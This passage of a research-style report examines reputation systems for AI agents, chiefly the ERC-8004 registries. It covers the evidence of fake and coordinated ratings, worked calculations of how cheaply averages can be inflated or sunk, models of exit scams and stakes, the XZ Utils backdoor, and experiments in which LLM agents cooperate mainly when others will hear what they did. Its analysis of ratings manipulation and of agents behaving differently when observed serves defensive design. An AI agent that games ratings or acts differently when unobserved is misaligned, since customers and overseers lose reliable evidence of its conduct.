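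The Reputation Registry accepts ratings from any wallet except those of the agent's registered owner and authorised operators. Each rating is a number, and the reviewer can add two labels, such as "quality" or "uptime", and a link to a file with further details, such as proof of payment. The reviewer can withdraw the rating later, and anyone can post a reply to it, for instance to show that the agent gave a refund. The registry stores no overall score, but a customer can supply a list of reviewers, and optionally a label, and get back the average of those reviewers' ratings.

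Earlier drafts of *ERC-8004* had stricter rules for ratings. In the first draft, from August 2025, customers had to register, as agents did, and could rate an agent only if it had authorised them when it accepted the job. A later draft kept the authorisation rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The version now in use has neither the authorisation rule nor the score limit. Authorisation would have kept strangers from posting malicious ratings, but a dishonest agent could have withheld it from customers who seemed likely to complain. Its operator could also have authorised fake customers, and the later draft acknowledges that Sybil attacks would still be possible.

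The Validation Registry is for checks on an agent's work. The agent's owner names a validator, which examines a job and posts a result from 0 to 100. A developer in the forum thread *ERC-8004* describes one method, in which a worker puts down a deposit and returns a result that anyone can dispute. The two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, which takes 11 rounds for a job of four billion steps, and the loser forfeits a deposit. This can show that a program ran as specified, but not that it was good at its task. Xiong and colleagues found no Validation Registry in operation on the main networks they studied, so the evidence to date consists of registrations and ratings.

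### Registered agents that do nothing

Xiong and colleagues collected the registrations and ratings on Ethereum and two cheaper networks, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the registries' launch until 13 May 2026. They also retrieved the files these records linked to and gathered data on x402 payments.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
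| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

The registrations total 173,473. The study counted services declared in the files, whether or not they worked, although the paper's abstract says the agents in the second row have a "live" service.

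Just over half of the identities on Ethereum had no link to a registration file. Most of those on BNB Smart Chain had one, but 49,187 agents, almost all of them on that network, shared the same one-line description of a trading agent. Owners who left the link out rarely added it later, and most who did added it within a day. An identity several months old may therefore be only a reserved number with no registration file linked to it.

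Reserving an identity number without linking a registration file is legitimate, but many identities reserved this way have ratings. On Base, 41% of rated agents had no such link, so it is unclear what service their reviewers could have used.

### Averages of unlike things

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a score that customers could rely on. The ratings must be comparable, a few hostile reviewers must not be able to move the score at will, each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than the value it puts at risk.

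The ratings are not comparable, because reviewers may enter almost any number and give it any label. Some use a scale of 0 to 5, others use 0 to 100, and some enter 1 to mean that an agent answered when called. On Base, 730 entries are revenue figures, some close to 5,000. If a satisfied customer gives the invoice agent 100 out of 100 and a monitoring service gives it a 1, meaning "reachable", its average is 50.5, even though both reports are as good as they could be.

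Filtering ratings by a single label helps only partly. On Ethereum, half of the 19 ratings labelled "review" were 4 or lower and a quarter were 86 or higher, so reviewers were apparently using two scales under the same label. Xiong and colleagues also compared the scores of agents registered on more than one network and found no significant correlation between networks. If the scores measured quality, an agent that scored well on Base should usually have scored well on Ethereum too.

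### Moving an average

Suppose that an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and that its operator wants to lift the average to a threshold *τ* by adding *k* ratings of 100. The new average will be (*nm* + 100*k*)/(*n* + *k*). Setting this to at least *τ* and solving for *k* gives

*k* ≥ *n*(*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*)

To raise an agent's average rating from 80 to 90, the operator needs 10 top ratings if the agent already has 10 ratings, and 300 if it has 300. Most agents have far fewer than 300 ratings. The average rated agent on Ethereum had two, and on all three networks the median agent needed one top rating to reach 90.

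That one rating cost a median of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Even 300 ratings, as many as the invoice agent has, would cost only 81 cents on Base. Among agents on Base with at least one payment that Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had taken in $0.70, 259 times the cost of one rating there, and the mean was $16.74. An agent's past income is only a rough guide to what someone could gain by faking its score, and such small sums also suggest that few customers were relying on the scores. The study did not examine whether anyone had lost money.

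The formula assumes that no rating can exceed 100. The registry has no such limit, so a single rating is always enough. To move an average from *m* to *τ*, it has to equal

(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

If an agent has 300 ratings averaging 80, one more rating of 3,090 would raise its average to 90. A single rating can also lower an average. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. This would not affect a customer who counts only ratings from a list of trusted reviewers, but most customers have no such list.

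A median would be harder to move than an average. Suppose all 300 of the invoice agent's ratings are 98 and new ratings must lie between 0 and 100. A rival could pull the average below 90 with 27 ratings of zero, for about 7 cents. Pulling the median below 90 would take about 300 ratings of zero, which would still cost only about 81 cents.

A median rating also doesn't show rare, serious failures. If an agent does perfect work for 95% of its customers and steals from the other 5%, its average rating might be 95, but its median would be 100. A firm about to give an agent access to its accounts would do better to check the share of very low ratings as well as the median, although that share is also easy to fake.

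### Ratings without evidence of a dealing

Reviewers can attach proof of payment or a reference to a particular job, but between 98.7% and 100% of ratings, depending on the network, had neither. Even among the Ethereum ratings whose attached files could be opened, 95.4% had no such evidence.

A reviewer may have hired the agent without attaching proof. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made the kind of stablecoin transfer that x402 uses, to anyone. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. During the study period, the other 93.8% cannot have used x402 to pay the agents they rated. They could have paid in some other way or used a free service, so this figure does not measure how many reviewers invented their dealings. But a customer cannot confirm from the blockchain that most of these dealings took place.

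### Reviewers with the same funder

Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers who might be working together by tracing where each wallet got its first money. A new wallet needs a little currency to pay transaction fees. If two reviewers' first deposits trace back to the same wallet, directly or through another reviewer, the method groups and flags them. The method also links wallets across the three networks.

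| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings written by flagged reviewers | 37.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |
| Median change in the remaining agents' scores | −7.0 | +10.3 | +9.0 |

These figures come from the main text of the October 2026 revision. The abstract gives slightly different figures for the third row (15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8%).

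Shared funding is a reasonable clue that wallets have the same operator, since someone who opens 80 wallets has to put money into all of them. But when customers of a crypto exchange withdraw money to new wallets, it usually comes from one of a few wallets owned by the exchange, so hundreds of strangers can look like a single group. Xiong and colleagues leave out funders that are smart contracts (programs on a blockchain), but neither the paper nor its appendices mention exchanges, whose wallets are typically ordinary accounts. Platforms that register identities for their users would cause the same problem if they also put a few cents into each user's wallet.

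Leaving out exchanges could miss fake reviewers, because an attacker could fund each one with a separate exchange withdrawal. The flagged shares could therefore be higher or lower than the true shares of fake reviewers. A random sample of ordinary wallets from the same network would help interpret them by showing how many of those wallets also share a first funder.

The case for coordination is strongest on BNB Smart Chain, where 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, or 74% of the network's total. Nearly three-quarters of those ratings were exactly 70, and the group posted 6,295 of them in its busiest 24 hours. Exchange customers acting independently would be unlikely to rate this way. The clearest example on Base is a set of 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, after which 79 of the wallets made no further transactions. But these wallets wrote only 800 of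 the network's 122,798 ratings, and the method behind the 90.6% figure excludes them because they received their first money through a smart contract.

On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings that claimed proof of payment, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the claim does not indicate honesty, because nobody verifies it. However, 669 of these ratings quoted an x402 payment number, and 668 of the numbers led to a real payment into the escrow account of one marketplace, which holds customers' money until a job is done. By the appendix's counts, flagged reviewers must have written at least 611 of those 668. The published figures fit two explanations. Operators may have been paying their own agents to make the ratings look real, or the marketplace's genuine customers may share a funder and the method flagged them by mistake.

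Coordinated ratings are not always meant to promote an agent. Removing the flagged ratings lowered the typical score on Ethereum, as expected if they were paid praise, but raised it on the other two networks. On Ethereum, the inflation was greatest among agents that declared a service, which are the ones customers might hire. On Base, the flagged reviewers rated agents of every kind, including more than 10,000 with no link to a registration file. Some of this activity may be automated testing, or an attempt to give wallets and agents a history for later use.

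### Counting separate reviewers

*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) describes the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum, all of which appeared within 7.7 hours on the opening day. They belonged to 394 wallets, and the ten largest owners held 51.4% of them. By early April, 628 of the agents had ratings. A single reviewer, apparently an automated monitor, had written 645 of the 980 ratings, mostly under the labels "liveness" and "trust". Ratings from such a monitor can be accurate and useful, but they show only that an agent responds to requests.

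Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, analysed Liu's dataset, so their results do not independently confirm Liu's. They found that 67 of the 10,000 agents declared a service and that only 18 had ratings from more than one reviewer.

OB-David found much the same pattern in a later count of 34,019 agents on Ethereum, up to 9 June 2026, published on the Ethereum Research forum as *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* About 95% of the agents had no reviewer, and only about 0.5% had two or more. Agents rarely rated one another. More active agents tended to have better reputations, though OB-David suggests they may simply have had more chances to receive feedback.

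A reader of the post objected that agents may deal with and assess each other without recording it on a blockchain. OB-David agreed that this was a serious limitation and added that Ethereum's fees discourage ratings, which are much more common on Base. In Xiong and colleagues' data, Base did have 40 times as many ratings as Ethereum, but it also had the highest share of flagged reviewers, so the additional ratings may add little evidence.

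Registrations have continued to grow. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) reports 530,266 across 16 networks by 1 September 2026, made by 321,100 registrants. Each registrant made 1.65 on average, compared with 25 per owner in Liu's data from the first day. Ownership may have spread out, but the lower average doesn't prove it, because one person can register from thousands of wallets.

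If one monitor had written all 300 of the invoice agent's good ratings, they would be the opinion of a single party that had never given the agent any work.

### Raw data instead of scores

According to its later draft, *ERC-8004* is meant to "make signals public and use the same schema", not to produce trustworthy scores. Outside services are supposed to decide which reviewers to believe and turn their ratings into scores. The draft warns that an average of everyone's ratings is open to Sybil attacks.

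This is a fair answer to some of the criticism, because nobody has to use the plain average, and a service could use the public ratings to measure trust from the customer's own position. Xiong and colleagues reply that the expected systems for judging reviewers have not appeared. Helixa, a service on Base, calculates its own score instead of using the plain average, but this protects only those who use it.

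Outside services also cannot recover information that nobody recorded. A service might try to match each rating to an earlier payment from the reviewer to the agent. This works when the customer pays directly into a wallet that only one agent uses. It fails when several agents share a wallet, or when the money goes through a marketplace's escrow account, because the payment does not show which agent earned it. Services could make the match reliably only if the standard changed.

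### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for the next version:

1. Define a single test of whether a registered agent is active, and hide inactive ones from searches.
2. Give each label a fixed unit and range, and reserve one label for an overall rating.
3. Replace the plain average with a median or an average that drops extreme values, limit how much each reviewer can contribute, and give more weight to scores with many separate reviewers.
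4. Require each rating to refer to a payment or job that others can verify, or at least mark the ratings that do.
5. Make influence cost more when more money is at stake, for example through a deposit that a reviewer loses after a successful dispute.
6. Group reviewers who share a funder or a verified identity, and cap each group's influence.

The first two would make the records much easier to read and would take little effort. The limit on each reviewer also seems overdue, since one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

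Tying feedback to payment would give limited protection, because an operator's fake customers can pay its own agent and lose only the 1.7-cent fee, as with Anduin. Including the cost of posting them on Base, 300 such ratings would cost about $6. Weighting ratings by the amount paid would make little difference, since the operator could reuse the same $200 for all 300 payments. A commission that the operator cannot recover would help more. If an independent marketplace kept 10% of every payment, 300 fake jobs at $200 each would cost $6,000. Honest sellers would have to pay the commission too. A strict payment rule would also shut out monitors that report whether an agent is working, as well as users of free services.

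Capping the influence of each funding group could give honest reviewers too little weight. If 500 independent customers had withdrawn money from the same exchange, their ratings might count as one rating. Grouping reviewers by verified identity would avoid this, but someone would have to verify those identities.

Xiong and colleagues sent their main findings to the standard's proposers and changed the paper in response to their comments. They have not built or tested the design they recommend, and in October 2026 they were still presenting it as advice for a future revision of the standard. Some developers have already implemented parts of it in their own software. Nuwa's version of the registry, for example, only accepts ratings between 0 and 100. This prevents anyone from submitting a single extreme rating, but someone could still submit a few hundred cheap ones within that range.

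## When it pays to abandon or exploit a good name

Even if all 300 of the invoice agent's good ratings come from separate customers who really hired it, the fifth premise can still fail, because the operator may gain more by cheating than the record is worth. An operator with a good record can attempt an exit scam, taking whatever customers have entrusted to the account and abandoning the record. If the record is already bad, the operator can escape it by whitewashing, or returning under a new name.

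### Why free names make every newcomer a suspect

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models what happens when anyone can freely take a new name. Players meet in random pairs over many rounds. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each round, a share *α* of the players leaves for good, and an equal number of newcomers replaces them. Players can look up the history of every name but can't tell a real newcomer from a cheat with a fresh name.

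If names were permanent, players could trust all newcomers and refuse to cooperate for one round with anyone who had just cheated. A cheater would gain 1 point and then lose 2. This rule fails when players can change names freely, because a cheater can take a new name and be trusted as a newcomer in the next round.

Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues". When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes cheats. A whitewasher has to pay these dues again after every change of name. A player who cheats gains 1 point, and is still in the market for the next round with probability 1 − *α*. There, under a new name, the player loses 2 points by paying dues to an established player or 1 point by missing the chance to collect them from a newcomer, which averages 2 − *α*. To cancel the gain, established players in a large market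 must therefore cheat newcomers with probability

1 / ((1 − *α*)(2 − *α*))

If 10% of players leave each round, this is about 58%, and the average payoff falls from 1 point to 0.95. If 20% leave, the average payoff falls to 0.89.

Newcomers' dues take many forms in practice. New sellers on eBay accept lower prices, which fits the 8.1% premium that buyers paid for Swanson's established name. People who traded Magic cards online expected traders with no reputation to mail their cards first.

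Friedman and Resnick prove that no rule does substantially better than imposing dues on all newcomers, even honest ones, in a large market where people occasionally make mistakes, provided that turnover is below 30% a round. An established name has to be worth enough more than a new one, or somebody will cheat and return under a new name. Dues create that gap with the smallest loss, because part of what the newcomer loses goes to the established player. The pair loses 1 point in total, compared with 2 if both refuse to cooperate. Players could waive the dues after any round in which nobody cheated, but in a large market somebody makes a mistake in almost every round. They could also all stop cooperating permanently after the first offence, but then one mistake or one vandal would end cooperation for everyone.

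By the same reasoning, discounts are better than tiny trial jobs, since a discount at least benefits the customer. But this model assumes a cheat can never gain more than 1 point at a time. Suppose new invoice agents had to charge 20% less for their first 100 jobs, so that each gave up $4,000. That would deter an operator from cheating a customer out of $1,000 and starting again, but not one who could steal $200,000. Every honest newcomer would also lose the $4,000.

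### Entry fees and one name per person

A market could charge an entry fee instead of dues. Sharing the fees among existing members would cause no overall loss, but some members might stay only to collect their share, and people who expected to leave soon would not get their money back. Keeping the fees or giving them away would put off honest people with little to spend.

Friedman and Resnick give an example in which a dollar matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. A fee would have to exceed 100 points to deter the rich players from cheating, but a poor player could expect to earn only about 10 points in total. Agent markets have the same problem, since a $1,000 fee would cost an honest newcomer the income from five invoice jobs but is only 0.5% of a $200,000 theft.

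Their preferred remedy is for a trusted intermediary to issue each person at most one special name per market. Customers would distrust anybody without one. Newcomers could then expect good treatment from the start, because a cheat could not return under a second special name.

The intermediary does not need to know which name belongs to whom if it uses a blind signature. Friedman and Resnick compare this method to sealing a letter in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. The applicant writes the new name in the letter, and the intermediary checks the applicant's identity and signs the outside of the envelope. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, which the intermediary never sees. The intermediary could still guess the name by watching which one first appears after an application, so a careful applicant would wait before using it.

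This removes the burden on honest newcomers, but a cheat could still borrow or buy other people's identities. The names also have to cover the right range of work. If they covered only invoice checking, an operator caught stealing could move on to travel booking. If they covered everything, anyone could link a person's dealings in areas the person would rather keep separate.

### What an operator gains by cheating

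A good reputation brings an operator more work and therefore more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an operator who decides each period whether to carry on honestly or to take what customers have entrusted to the agent and start again.

How much customers entrust to the agent depends on its score and on the depth of its record, which is the amount of evidence behind the score. A high score attracts more business when it rests on 300 ratings than on three. A purchasing agent that spends its clients' money for them can illustrate the rest of the model.

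| Symbol | Meaning | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Volume entrusted to the agent each period | $100,000 a quarter |
| *f* | Fee for honest work, as a share of volume | 5% |
| *θ* | Extractable share: how much of the volume a cheat can take | 80% |
| *k* | Direct cost of restarting | $0 |
| *s* | Stake lost after cheating, as a share of volume | 0%, then 10% |
| *a* | Cost per period of tying up each dollar of stake | $0 |
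| *β* | Discount factor: today's value of a dollar due next period | 0.95 |

The temptation to cheat is the value of cheating minus the value of honesty:

temptation = (*θ* − *s* − *f*)*v* − *k* + *asv* + *βV*(new) − [*βV*(old) − *c*]

The first term is what the operator can take by cheating now, minus the stake and fee it would forfeit. The second is the cost of setting up again. The third is the cost of tying up a stake, which only an honest operator keeps paying. *V*(new) is the value of the position the operator restarts from. The final bracket is *V*(old), the value of keeping the established position, minus *c*, the cost of doing good work.

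Suppose that the agent's volume stays constant and that good work costs nothing extra. An honest operator earns $5,000 a quarter, and at a discount factor of 0.95 that income is worth $5,000/0.05, or $100,000, today. A cheat takes $80,000 at once. If the new account is worth $30,000 next quarter, it is worth $28,500 today, so cheating yields $108,500, which is more than honesty does. Forfeiting a $10,000 stake would reduce the cheat's total to $98,500, making honesty more profitable.

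Whether cheating pays depends heavily on how easily the operator can rebuild a reputation. Without a stake, cheating pays only if the new account is worth more than about $21,000. That is more likely if the operator can buy an aged account or 300 fake ratings for a few dollars, or can also steal from the new account's first customers. The risk of such theft is another reason for customers to trust newcomers with very little.

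### When a better reputation makes things worse

A better reputation increases both the amount the operator can steal and the future fees they would lose by stealing. If the new account is still worth $30,000, the fee determines which grows faster.

| Quarterly volume | Temptation with a 5% fee | Temptation with a 3% fee |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $18,500 | $38,500 |
| $100,000 | $8,500 | $48,500 |
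| $200,000 | −$11,500 | $68,500 |

With a 5% fee, the agent becomes safer as it gets more business. With a 3% fee, it becomes more dangerous. Gatta and colleagues show that, when reputations change slowly, temptation rises with reputation if

(*θ* − *s*)(1 − *β*) + *as* > *f*

Without a stake, the left-hand side for the purchasing agent is 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%. The condition shows only whether temptation is rising or falling, so an agent whose temptation is rising can still be safe at every volume it is likely to reach.

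Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model on a computer, with an extractable share of 70% and a fee of 6%. Larger stakes and more weight on future income generally narrowed the range of reputations at which cheating paid. In one set of runs, raising the stake in steps to 30% eventually eliminated that range. When reputations changed faster, the simple condition became less accurate, and the temptation to cheat rose with reputation in some cases and fell in others.

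In one comparison of two punishments, cheating was generally more attractive when the operator could keep the old name with a lower score than when it had to start again. A plain average makes keeping the name very easy. If 300 customers have given an agent five stars and a theft victim gives it one, its average is still 4.99.

### One unusually large job

A 10% stake made cheating unprofitable for the purchasing agent at its usual volume. Suppose a new client offers it a single job worth $200,000. Honest work on the job brings in an extra $10,000 in fees, which raises the value of staying honest to $110,000. If the agent cheats, it can take 80% of $300,000, which is $240,000, and it still has the new account worth $28,500. After losing its 10% stake of $30,000, it is left with $238,500, more than twice the value of staying honest.

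Steady growth in volume raises future fees along with the amount at risk, but a single large job brings only one extra fee. For honesty to pay, the stake would have to be 8.5% of the usual volume plus 75% of the extra job, a total of $158,500. With the 10% stake, an extra job of about $2,300 would be enough to make cheating more profitable than honesty.

As the extra job grows, the required share approaches 75%, the extractable share minus the fee. Gatta and colleagues derive a similar threshold for an operator who considers only the current period. A stake that large makes cheating unprofitable even for someone who does not care about future income, such as an owner about to retire.

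When the stakes are smaller, the model depends on the operator weighing future income against a quick gain. Whether AI agents themselves respond to such incentives is a separate question. Someone who hijacks another operator's agent loses neither the stake nor the reputation, but the threat of losing them gives the real operator a reason to prevent hijacking.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

The best-documented recent case of an attacker building trust for years before abusing it is the attack on XZ Utils, a set of open-source tools for compressing files. Several versions of Linux loaded XZ Utils code into the program that handles remote logins. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how somebody using the name "Jia Tan" gained control of the project.

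Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch to XZ in October 2021, and more useful ones followed. In spring 2022, one or more people using the names "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" began to complain that the maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow. Collin replied that XZ was an unpaid hobby project and mentioned long-term mental health problems. The complaints continued, and in June Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already". Many of the complainers' email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, so these identities were probably invented to pressure Collin.

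By the end of 2022 Jia Tan was a co-maintainer and, as The Intercept (2024) explains, could add code without anyone's approval. In February 2024, almost 28 months after submitting a first patch, Jia Tan hid a backdoor in files that looked like ordinary test data. It would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in. Andres Freund discovered it and published a warning on 29 March, about five weeks after the first release that contained it. By then it had reached several test versions of Linux and openSUSE Tumbleweed, which receives updates continuously. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, it was apparently caught before anybody could exploit it.

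Jia Tan spent more than two years submitting good patches, but having to do that work did not deter the attack because access to so many computers was worth far more. Jia Tan also had no fee income to lose. In the model's terms, *f* was zero, so a better reputation could only increase the temptation to attack. If the aim was always to plant a backdoor, the good patches were a means to that end, and Jia Tan was a patient version of the agent that waits for a large job.

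The threat of losing money would have been a poor deterrent here, since nobody knows what the access was worth to the attacker. Requiring a second person to approve every change, however long the contributor's record, would have made the attack harder. The reviewer would also have had to examine the published download, because part of the malicious code was not in the public source files.

### What stakes cost

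An honest operator gets a stake back, which is its advantage over an entry fee, and an operator loses it only after proven misconduct (called "slashing"). At its usual volume, the purchasing agent needs a minimum stake of $8,500 if tying up the money costs nothing. If the operator could otherwise earn 2% a quarter on the money, honest work becomes less profitable and the minimum rises to about $14,200.

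A larger stake can even make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business, if the money would earn a high enough return elsewhere. Gatta and colleagues show that this does not make honest agents cheat as long as honest work stays profitable, but they leave open what happens when the stake costs more than the fee brings in. Paying interest on stakes would reduce the problem.

Gatta and colleagues also find that stakes can lower the quality of honest work. A stake makes each dollar of business less profitable, so the operator has less reason to spend money on attracting more. A customer could end up with an agent that is less likely to steal but checks invoices less carefully. They therefore advise setting the stake no higher than is needed to prevent cheating.

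Requiring large stakes also excludes small operators. The invoice agent earns $30,000 a year from 150 jobs, so its operator is unlikely to have $158,500 to put down for one job. An established company might have the money, even if its agent is worse.

### Escrow, insurance and late payment

Under ERC-8183, an Ethereum standard proposed in February 2026, a program holds the customer's payment in escrow until an "evaluator" decides whether to release or refund it.

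In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain when escrow is enough. If an agent makes a slide deck, the customer risks only the fee, which escrow protects. If an agent trades with the customer's money, it must receive the money before anyone can judge the result, so escrow doesn't cover most of the possible loss. In the invoice job, escrow would likewise protect the firm's $200 but not its bank accounts.

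For jobs like these, Hua and colleagues, some of whom work for companies that build payment systems for agents, propose adding an underwriter. The underwriter charges a premium, may demand collateral from the operator, and compensates the customer if the agent fails in a way the contract covers. Construction firms already use performance bonds in a similar way.

Insurance lets a small operator take on a large job without having $158,500 of its own, but the underwriter still has to estimate the risk. If the underwriter thinks there is a 1% chance of losing $200,000, the premium must be at least $2,000, ten times the invoice agent's fee. A $20 premium would require the chance to be one in 10,000, and 300 clean jobs are too few to establish that. Friedman and Resnick point out that insurance can also make customers careless.

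Customers can also delay payment. If the purchasing agent's clients paid two quarters in arrears, they would always owe it $10,000, which resembles a 10% stake that the operator never had to put up in advance. The delay gives an operator who plans to leave the market soon more to lose, but $10,000 is far too little to deter an $80,000 theft.

Delayed payment has even less effect on an operator who plans to stay. The loss of all later fees already counts against cheating, and an established agent has the same stream of payments coming in at any moment, whether or not they are late. The delay matters mainly because a new account would also wait two quarters for its first fee. This reduces the value of restarting from $28,500 to about $25,700, so cheating would still yield $105,700, compared with $100,000 for honesty. Honest newcomers would also have to work for six months before anyone paid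 them.

### Limiting what a customer can lose

Customers can also reduce the amount that an agent holds at any one time. If the purchasing agent received its $100,000 in two instalments, and got the second only after accounting for the first, a cheat could take $40,000 rather than $80,000. Adding the value of the new account would bring the total gain from cheating to $68,500, which is less than the $100,000 that honesty is worth, so the operator would need no stake.

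The highest safe limit on the amount at risk is the value of carrying on minus the value of restarting, divided by the share a cheat can take. For the purchasing agent, this is about $89,000 with a 5% fee. With a 3% fee, it is about $39,000 and rises by 75 cents for each extra dollar of quarterly volume. Customers who let the amount at risk grow as fast as the agent's business would therefore always be over the limit. A better score raises the limit only if it brings the operator more future income.

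AgentValve, the payment system that Zhang and colleagues propose, sets limits automatically. A new provider pays a non-refundable fee and gets a starting limit equal to that fee, so a fraudster who pays $200 for a new name can steal no more than $200 with it. Each time a customer rates a payment well, that customer's trust in the provider increases by the amount of the payment.

The limit may grow too fast to prevent an exit scam. A customer who always spent up to the limit could double it with each good rating, taking it from $200 to more than $200,000 in about eleven jobs. By then the provider would have done about $200,000 of satisfactory work, but a fraudster who broke even on that work would have paid only the original $200 for the chance to steal another $200,000. If the limit rose by 10 cents for each dollar of well-rated work, the fraudster would have to do about $2 million of work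 to reach the same limit, but honest providers would have to wait just as long for their first large job.

Some exposure is hard to reduce by making the job smaller. An agent with the firm's banking password can empty the account even on a small job. The firm could instead give the invoice agent copies of its bank statements and no power to make payments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends requiring the principal's explicit approval before an agent makes an irreversible or high-value transaction. Both measures reduce the extractable share. In the formula, cutting that share from 80% to 70% has the same effect as a 10% stake that costs nothing to hold, although the approvals take somebody's time.

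### Who decides that an agent has cheated

Slashing a stake requires somebody to rule that the agent misbehaved. Friedman and Resnick saw this as the main drawback of bonds compared with entry fees, which need no judge. The examples above also assume that every theft is discovered. If customers could prove only half of the thefts, and an agent whose theft went unproven kept its account and stake, the purchasing agent would need a stake of about 84% of its volume instead of 8.5%.

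A judge can also wrongly take an honest operator's stake. If this happened to a $10,000 stake once in every hundred quarters, the expected loss would be $100 a quarter, or 2% of the agent's fees. Escrow would do more harm than good if the evaluator sided with whoever offered a bribe.

AgentValve relies on the paying customer, not a separate judge, to assess the result. If the customer leaves no feedback before a deadline, the system treats the result as neutral and releases the reserved trust. A duplicate payment found only at the year-end audit would probably miss the deadline. A longer deadline would let customers report more such errors, but would also tie up honest agents' limits for longer.

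*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that contracts for large commitments name an arbitrator, set standards of evidence and allow a cancellation period. It notes that disputes can proceed only at human speed, while an agent can move stolen money in seconds. A stake therefore has to stay locked until the complaint period ends, which adds to its cost.

Narrowing the question can make judging easier. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes that providers register and insure specific promises that an agent will not break a given policy. A promise never to send money to an account outside an approved list would be easy to check against bank records, but if the promise were to check invoices carefully, a person would still need to look at the work and decide whether a missed duplicate was carelessness or an honest mistake.

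## How language model agents use reputation and respond to it

In the incentive model above, an operator decides whether to cheat, but an agent also makes many smaller choices that its operator never sees, such as how carefully to check the last few hundred of 4,000 invoices. Researchers have tested whether agents behave better when others will hear what they did. They have also built simulated markets where agents act as buyers, which show how well agents judge sellers.

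### When others will hear about it

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) had 20 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, play three games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns nothing and the other earns 5. The other two games involved joining an inconvenient energy-saving scheme and sharing investment proceeds as promised.

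In some runs, the agents used a system called RepuNet. After each encounter, they wrote a short assessment of their partner and of themselves, passed on gossip if they wished, and decided whether to deal with that partner again. In the last five rounds, cooperation averaged 93%, 85% and 98% in the three games, compared with 9%, 19% and 17% without RepuNet. Two other models gave similar results in the prisoner's dilemma.

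These effects are very large, but fear of a bad reputation may not explain all of them. Half of the agents had prompts describing them as altruistic. RepuNet also made each agent assess its own trustworthiness and willingness to help, which could encourage good behaviour even if nobody else saw the answer. Removing gossip lowered cooperation by only two to four percentage points, so the agents seem to have relied mostly on their own dealings with a partner, which a firm hiring an agent for the first time does not have.

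In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested reputation among strangers more directly. Nine agents played 36 rounds of a game in which one agent could give up 1 point so that another gained 5, and no pair met twice. Every agent had instructions in its prompt to maximise its own total. In some versions, the recipient then posted a public message about the other agent, ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

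| Model | No messages | Messages, no announced end | Messages, future points worth little | Messages, announced end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 52% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 27% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 24% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 50% | 0% |
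| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 96% |

Messages raised cooperation for every model when the agents expected the game to continue. In theory, selfish players can then keep cooperating if a point in the next round is worth at least *c*/*b* points now, which here is 0.2. DeepSeek's reasoning model followed this closely. It helped in every round when a point next round was worth 0.99 points now, in 80% of rounds at 0.5, and in none at 0.1. GPT-4o mini helped almost regardless of this value, so its cooperation depended less on calculations about its reputation.

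The game lasted 36 rounds in every version, and only the prompt differed. Agents were told either that play would continue indefinitely or that it would stop after round 36, and this change took DeepSeek's reasoning model from 100% to zero. Agents who knew the end were also advised to reason backwards from the last round, which may have made the drop steeper. Still, an agent that learns its account will close next month might make less effort to protect its ratings, as some eBay sellers seem to do before they leave the market.

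### Forgiveness, lies and lasting names

Agents can also punish too harshly. Ren and colleagues cite *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025), which found that models often stopped cooperating for good after a single betrayal. Those models were reacting to how a partner had treated them, not to a stranger's record, so the result may not carry over to ratings. If it did, it would hurt many honest sellers, since even a careful agent is likely to make at least one mistake in 300 jobs.

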